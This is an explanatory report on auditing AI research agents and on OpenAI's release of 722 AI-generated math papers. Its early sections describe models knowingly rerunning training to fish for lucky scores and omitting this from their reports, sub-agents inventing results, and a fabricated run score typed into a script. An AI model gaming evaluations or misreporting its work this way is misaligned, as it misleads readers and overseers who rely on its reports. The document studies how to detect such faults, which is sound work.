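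*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two 2026 models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips to invent a training method for language models. The aim was to match the gains from a recent paper that neither model had seen. When progress stalled, both knowingly took advantage of chance variation by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model, but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol's report left its reruns out. After the evaluators excluded the lucky gains and allowed for Sol's slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the improvement the models were trying to match, and Fable 5's achieved none.

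Choosing a metric after seeing the results has a similar effect. If a study measures five independent outcomes and the treatment affects none of them, at least one will pass the 5% threshold about 23% of the time. Luo and colleagues tested whether the systems chose metrics this way by giving them two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, then corrupting the test labels so that one came out lower.

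Neither system consistently picked the more flattering measure, so their choices seem arbitrary rather than self-serving. The order of the instructions influenced which measures Agent Laboratory reported. With one measure listed first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the other measure was higher. With the other listed first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the set-up, and used something else. Someone who reads only the paper can't tell whether a measure was chosen arbitrarily or because it was flattering.

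A plan that names the metric, the number of runs and the rule for choosing between them would expose both kinds of selection, provided the agent can't change it later. *Into the Unknown* asked for such records, including a timestamped plan written before the evaluation. In 128 of the 135 submissions, at least one required file or record was missing or inadequate.

### Conclusions that go too far

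In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. It had six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' original authors reviewed the agent's two submissions and rejected both.

One question was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model had changed in character. The agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none of them helped, and concluded that no internal signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". An AI reviewer had already objected during the run that six hand-designed statistics could not establish the claim. The agent generally responded to such criticism by adding caveats instead of designing a better experiment.

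The expert audit in *Kosmos* (2025) suggests that interpretation is the weakest part of an agent's analysis. The Kosmos system spends many hours analyzing a dataset and reading related papers, then writes a report that links each statement to code or a source. For the audit, scientists marked each of 102 statements from its reports as supported or refuted.

| Type of statement | Share supported |
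|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Literature review | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

The figures may be slightly too favorable, because the experts had help that an ordinary reader would not have had. They could at first answer "unsure", and if the problem was in the statement, the researchers clarified it or supplied more information and then asked for a definite answer.

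The first and third rows differ because an expert can rerun an analysis to see whether patients with a disease have more of some protein, but whether the protein causes the disease is a matter of interpretation. The same data may fit several explanations, so a report can have a wrong main conclusion even when 79% of its statements are right.

### Tracing a number to its source

An auditor can test a reported number by following it back to the raw data. Suppose an agent reports that an image classifier is right 83.0% of the time, averaged over five runs on the same 500 test images. Its table lists scores of 82.4%, 83.6%, 81.8%, 84.2% and 83.0%. These do average 83.0%, so the paper is consistent with itself. The auditor then opens the script that produced the table:

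```
scores = [read("run1"), read("run2"), read("run3"), 0.842, read("run5")]
```

Four of the scores come from saved output, but someone or something typed in the fourth. The auditor compares run 4 with run 3:

| Place to look | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Table in the paper | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| Script | Reads the score from the run's output | Contains the number itself |
| Log | "409 of 500 correct" | Stops in epoch 7, out of memory |
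| Raw predictions | 500 rows, 409 of which match the true labels | No file |

A reader can trace run 3's score back to the individual images, but run 4's only to the script, because that run crashed before it produced a score. The four real runs average 82.7%, so run 4's invented score changed the average by only 0.3 points, and nothing in the paper would have looked odd.

The auditor should recount the raw predictions as well as read the log, because an agent that can write to the log can put false entries in it. The auditor should also confirm that the 500 images are the original ones, for example by comparing file hashes. Counting the rows would have exposed some of the substitutions that Luo and colleagues found. If the budget allows, the auditor can repeat a run with its recorded seed.

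Searching the files for 0.842 can't replace these steps, because the search may succeed for the wrong reason. For example, run 2 might have reached 84.2% on its training images at some point. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how often such false matches occur in the *Into the Unknown* submissions by slightly altering reported numbers to make them wrong. They found that 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the agent's files. In one submission on quantum computing, the agent reported that its method increased the number of certain operations by a factor of 1.57. The only match the researchers could find for 1.57 was the time in seconds that a step had taken.

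They therefore wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on the matching value in the files. Of 211 hand-checked numbers, 158 were traceable to the right result and 53 were not. The program approved 78 of the traceable numbers and 7 of the others. Because it missed the other 80 traceable numbers, someone needs to look at any number a program like this can't trace, but that alone isn't evidence that the number was invented. A model given the same evidence recognized about 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 that were not.

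### How much code and logs help

Luo and colleagues tested whether an auditor needs more than the paper. For each of four faults (a poor choice of test data, leakage, misuse of metrics and selective reporting), they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the fault. They planted some of the faults, because leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own work. A Gemini model then judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code.

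| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 51% | 74% |
| Faulty projects flagged | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects flagged by mistake | 44% | 30% |

With the paper alone, the model did about as well as random guessing. The extra files helped most with leakage, raising the share of correct judgments from 45.5% to 80%, because the code shows which data the program trains on.

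Even with the files, this auditor is only a filter. If one paper in ten has a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the papers it flags for that fault will have it. The auditor is a 2025 model, and a newer one would probably do better. The result still shows that the paper alone contained almost none of the information the auditor needed.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, an automatic reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, between its averages for papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59). When three agents reviewed the papers with access to the code and logs, Claude Code's average dropped by 0.85. Part of the drop may be due to stricter reviewing, but the agents also found faults in the code and logs that they could not have found from the manuscripts alone.

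A judge with full access may still check only the most prominent numbers. The grading in *Into the Unknown* included only two or three items per paper about tracing numbers, and it rated Claude Opus 5.5's integrity slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Alfaqeeh and colleagues' tracing program approved 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers and 63% of Sol's. They suspect that Opus 5.5's headline figures are right and its other numbers are less reliable, but they have not confirmed this with a larger sample.

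*Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, an automatic auditor that searches a paper's code for each thing the paper claims, then runs the program to see whether it behaves as described. Running the program can catch a method that is in the code but never used. It doesn't help when the auditor can't inspect the source of the data, as is usually the case in laboratory science.

### A prediction tested in the laboratory

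An audit can show that a number came from the data, but only an experiment outside the computer can test whether the data reflect how nature works.

Robin, a system built by the research organization FutureHouse, proposes treatments for a disease, suggests experiments and analyzes the results. Luo and colleagues note that human researchers conduct the experiments. In 2025 Robin proposed using ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin's hypothesis was that the drug would help certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. When the researchers tested it on such cells in the laboratory, the cells cleared more debris.

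This evidence is stronger than a computer analysis alone, because Robin could not produce the measurements itself. But members of the team that built Robin confirmed the effect, so this was not an independent replication. Many drugs that work on cells in a dish fail in patients, so the experiment supports Robin's prediction about the cells but does not show whether ripasudil treats the disease.

### Deception or a failure to report failure

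In the audit example, the line with 0.842 might have carried the comment "placeholder, replace after rerun". The agent would then have meant to fix the number and lost track of it, perhaps when a summary replaced its working context. Without the comment, the agent might have entered the number to hide the crash. The paper is equally wrong either way, and run 4's score is fabricated because no run produced it. Whether it was also deception depends on what the agent knew when it wrote the paper.

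Alfaqeeh and colleagues argue that most false numbers are closer to bad record-keeping than to invention. Of the 53 hand-checked numbers without proper support, 47 appeared somewhere in the agent's files, attached to a different experiment, measure or run, and six appeared nowhere. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly nine in ten of the numbers the researchers deliberately made wrong also matched something in the files, so most invented numbers would too. Their individual examples are more convincing. One agent gave 0.9992 as the accuracy of its new method, but 0.99920 was the saved result of the existing method it was comparing against, and a mix-up explains that match much better than chance.

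Some agents have also reported failure honestly. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting in either of their main runs. The agents started with ambitious claims and dropped them when the results were negative. Sub-agents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case before the final draft.

The reruns by Fable 5 and Sol are the strongest case for using the word "deception". According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both models recognized that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. They went ahead anyway, and neither report properly explained this. Owen and Bye still consider it unclear how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. But a person who did this with the same understanding would be misleading the reader, so it is reasonable to call the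 models' reports misleading without settling whether models have intentions in the human sense.

An auditor usually has only the files, which can show that a result is fabricated but rarely why. "Fabricated" is therefore the better word for what the files show, with "deception" kept for cases where a transcript shows that the model knew the result was fabricated. Accidental and knowing misreporting also need different remedies. If a script fills in every table from saved output and prints "run failed" where there is none, an agent can no longer misplace a number or forget a placeholder. An agent can still knowingly report only its luckiest run, because that number comes from real data. To catch this, someone has to count the agent's runs.

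## Reporting results, failures and corrections

To tell whether a model's success was lucky, readers need to know how many times it was run. Outsiders learn this only if the people responsible report it, along with the problems the model failed to solve and any errors found after publication. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems and withdrew three within a day. The release disclosed more than most announcements do, but left out much of what an outsider would need to judge it.

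### What OpenAI disclosed

The manuscripts came from the same unreleased model that had produced the Navier-Stokes proof in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI said most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

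OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which is hard to convert into money. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly guess that each result cost $100 to $1,000. They also point out that OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Those ten are under 3% of the total and may not be typical.

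An average can hide large exceptions. OpenAI said that two results did not follow its standard procedure. One is a special case of the Hodge conjecture. The other shows that the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. A person edited that paper for readability, and Leech and colleagues infer from the exception that the result needed far more than three hours. Without this disclosure, a reader might have assumed that the two most striking papers took no longer than the rest.

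### What 372 out of 4,000 means

OpenAI claimed a solution or some progress on 372 of 4,000 problems (9.3%). The breakdown by Leech and colleagues shows that the share with a full solution is lower.

| Outcome | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed solution or progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| Claimed full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| Complete Lean proof | About 156 | 3.9% |

The count in the last row may include some partial results. As of October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, so the solutions counted there were not yet verified.

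Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the 372 problems have Lean proofs, while the Xena Project reported in November that about 45% of the 722 papers do. Both figures can be right because they count different things. OpenAI had also said it would keep adding Lean proofs, which may account for part of the difference. The 42% is the better guide to how many problems have a machine-checked answer, and the 45% to how many papers still need a human referee. Both slightly overstate how much has been checked, since the Lean code sometimes covers less than the paper's main theorem.

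A success rate also depends on which problems the model tried. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The most likely explanation is that the two rates describe different sets of problems. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 problems were easy ones that nobody had seriously tried, and the model solved 180 of these and 192 of the other 3,800. The overall rate would still be 9.3%, but the model would have solved 90% of the easy problems and only 5% of the rest. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from nine mathematicians who advise on such releases, therefore asks companies to say how they chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" the model failed to solve.

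Failed attempts also raise the cost of each result. If the three-hour average covers only successful attempts, and failed ones took about as long, each result took about 32 hours including failures (3 × 4,000/372). At the prices Leech and colleagues guess, that is roughly $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

OpenAI's release of ten results in August had a similar ambiguity. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model, and the model wrote the Lean proofs, so the finished papers must have cost more.

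### One wrong sign, three withdrawn papers

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. For example, a construction that works only because a − a = 0 fails if the correct expression is a + a. The two dependent papers may have contained no mistakes of their own, but they relied on the invalid construction. The results of all three papers are now unproved, though they may still be true.

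OpenAI withdrew three papers, attaching an explanation of the gap to each, and revised 14 others, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and replaced an outdated citation. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 papers, or 2.4%, within a few days.

The three withdrawals and 17 changes do not give an error rate. All three withdrawals came from one mistake, and specialists can have read only a small part of the release in a day or two. The counts are lower limits, and they depend as much on how many people have looked as on how good the papers are. To estimate the real rate, specialists would have to read in full a random sample of the papers without a Lean proof. If 3 papers out of 30 had a fatal error, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 27%. That range is wide, but it includes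 an upper limit, which a count of reported errors cannot provide.

It also matters who found the sign error. If an outside reader found it, publishing the paper worked as a check. If OpenAI found it by checking the paper again, the company could have rechecked it before publishing. It is unclear from 金融界's summary of the announcement who found the error.

A single error could again invalidate several papers, because many of them build on each other. Four other papers in the release cite the zeta result, though Lean has checked that one. A 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem is at greater risk because it relies on two other new results from the release, both of which Leech and colleagues describe as unconfirmed. The problem, in this version, is whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance of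 being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be 0.95³, or about 86%. A release of connected papers should therefore list which ones depend on which, so that readers can see what a withdrawal affects.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that fixing papers, or withdrawing them when no fix is possible, is an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts. Leech and colleagues also call such repairs normal in frontier mathematics. The comparison is fair about the errors, but it leaves out the author's responsibility. AGMAI notes that, by long-standing custom, mathematicians who post a paper understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take responsibility for its content. Many of the October papers may not have had such an author. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof could have problems, and a researcher who had worked on Navier-Stokes doubted that anyone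 had properly checked them all.

### What announcements leave out

Adamczewski and Bloom list five things that announcements of AI solutions tend to omit, four of which come from a lecture by Tao. The October release covered some of these better than others.

| Often missing | In the October release |
|---|---|
| Failures | The total number of problems attempted, about 4,000 |
| Cost | An average per result |
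| Human help | A general description, with the prompts for ten results |
| Contamination (how much of the solution was already in the literature) | Citations, which OpenAI promised to improve in future releases |
| Comparison between models | Results from one model, which outsiders cannot test |

Contamination is the hardest of these to report because even the company may not know where an idea came from. AGMAI therefore asks the company to search the literature for all ideas related to the proofs and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently.

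Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark is an example of fuller reporting. They gave five models one attempt each at the same 68 open Erdős problems, 340 attempts in total, without human help and with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

That record is consistent with OpenAI's 372 results. Bloom picked problems that seemed especially difficult and interesting, and OpenAI used a model that outsiders did not have. The benchmark also gave no credit for a correct argument that a model could not formalize in Lean. But the benchmark is better evidence than OpenAI's results of how often a given model succeeds under known conditions, because its problems, budget and failures are all public.

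Companies can report this way too. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covered all ten problems in the February batch, which someone else had chosen, so readers could count the failures as well as the successes.

### Who pays for the checking

In September 2026, mathematicians published an open letter called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed it. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the signatories warned that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatens the purpose of mathematical research.

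OpenAI's response to the letter led to AGMAI, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, says that its nine members are independent of the AI companies and are unpaid. On September 21, OpenAI introduced the group in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* and announced that the new model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems. AGMAI asked mathematicians how a company should release results it had announced without details, and received over 600 replies. It published its recommendations on September 29, a week before the release.

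AGMAI first asked companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on private models. OpenAI declined, saying it needed such tests to develop tools for mathematics and science. If companies continue, AGMAI recommends that they themselves add citations and rewrite each proof as a normal mathematical paper. It also recommends that they put the papers in a repository that no AI company controls and pay for the work of understanding them, with existing nonprofit institutions deciding who gets the money.

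OpenAI followed part of this advice. It put the papers in its own GitHub repository, where earlier versions stay public, and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives. It also promised to fund workshops and conferences on major results.

The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of professional mathematicians, rejected the release altogether. AHM (2026) called it "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Tao reposted the statement on his blog.

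There is a good case for releasing results quickly, because other people can then use them or find mistakes in them. Within days of the release, by October 10, someone outside OpenAI had repeated the Lean check of the zeta result, and a follow-up paper had appeared. Keeping results private also gives the company and its chosen experts a head start over everyone else.

AGMAI accepts much of this case. It recommends that companies release significant results as soon as possible. In late October, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a request on AGMAI's website that OpenAI stop delaying another result, since its Lean proof was complete and there was "no scientific reason" to wait. So AGMAI and OpenAI disagree more about who does the work after a release than about how soon to release results.

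The critics have the stronger argument on that question. First Proof's June referees took about a day and a half to check each solution of up to 12 pages. At that rate, checking the roughly 400 October papers without Lean code would take about 600 days, or nearly three working years. It could take much longer if many of the papers are as long as the one on Hilbert's tenth problem. Leech and colleagues estimate that the model produced each result for no more than about $1,000, not counting failed attempts.

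Experts need time to work out which of the 400 papers are important, even if the rest can wait, and they may not be able to ask the model's users about a difficult step. OpenAI's workshops should help with the major results but are unlikely to pay for anyone to referee the ordinary ones.

As with the Yang–Mills material, the better default is still to publish promptly and label what nobody has checked, but the company should pay for a substantial part of the remaining checking. Constantin reports that OpenAI's advisers described the October release as "the beginning, not the completion".

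### A disclosure list

Most projects are far smaller than OpenAI's and can report everything a reader needs in a page or two. The example entries below describe an imaginary project that gave a model 40 problems.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Every problem tried, how people chose it, and the outcome | All 40 graph theory problems on a public list on March 1, with three runs each; 3 claimed solutions, 2 partial results, 35 failures |
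| Cost | Computing costs, including failures, and people's time | $2,400 in total, or $800 per claimed solution, plus 11 days of expert time |
| Human input | The model, the prompts and any help people gave | Model version and all prompts attached; a person suggested one lemma for problem 17 |
| Checks | Who or what checked each result, and what they checked | Problem 5: Lean proof, with the statement read by a specialist. Problem 17: two specialists read the whole proof. Problem 31: model reviewer only |
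| Known gaps | Unproved steps, reliance on other new results, and unfinished searches | The proof for problem 31 uses an unpublished theorem; the literature search covered only papers in English |
| Corrections | A dated log, with old versions still available | One entry so far |

The people who checked a result should agree to the description of what they checked. A specialist who read only the main argument should not be described as having verified the calculations.

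An entry in the correction log should tell someone who relied on the old version what has changed. For the imaginary project, it might read:

> May 9, problem 31, version 2. A reader found a minus sign in Lemma 4 that should be a plus. The proof of the main theorem fails, and we could not repair it, so we have withdrawn the theorem. We do not know whether it is true. None of our other results depends on it. Version 1 is still available, marked as withdrawn.

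The project must then also update its totals to two claimed solutions out of 40 problems, at a cost of $1,200 each.
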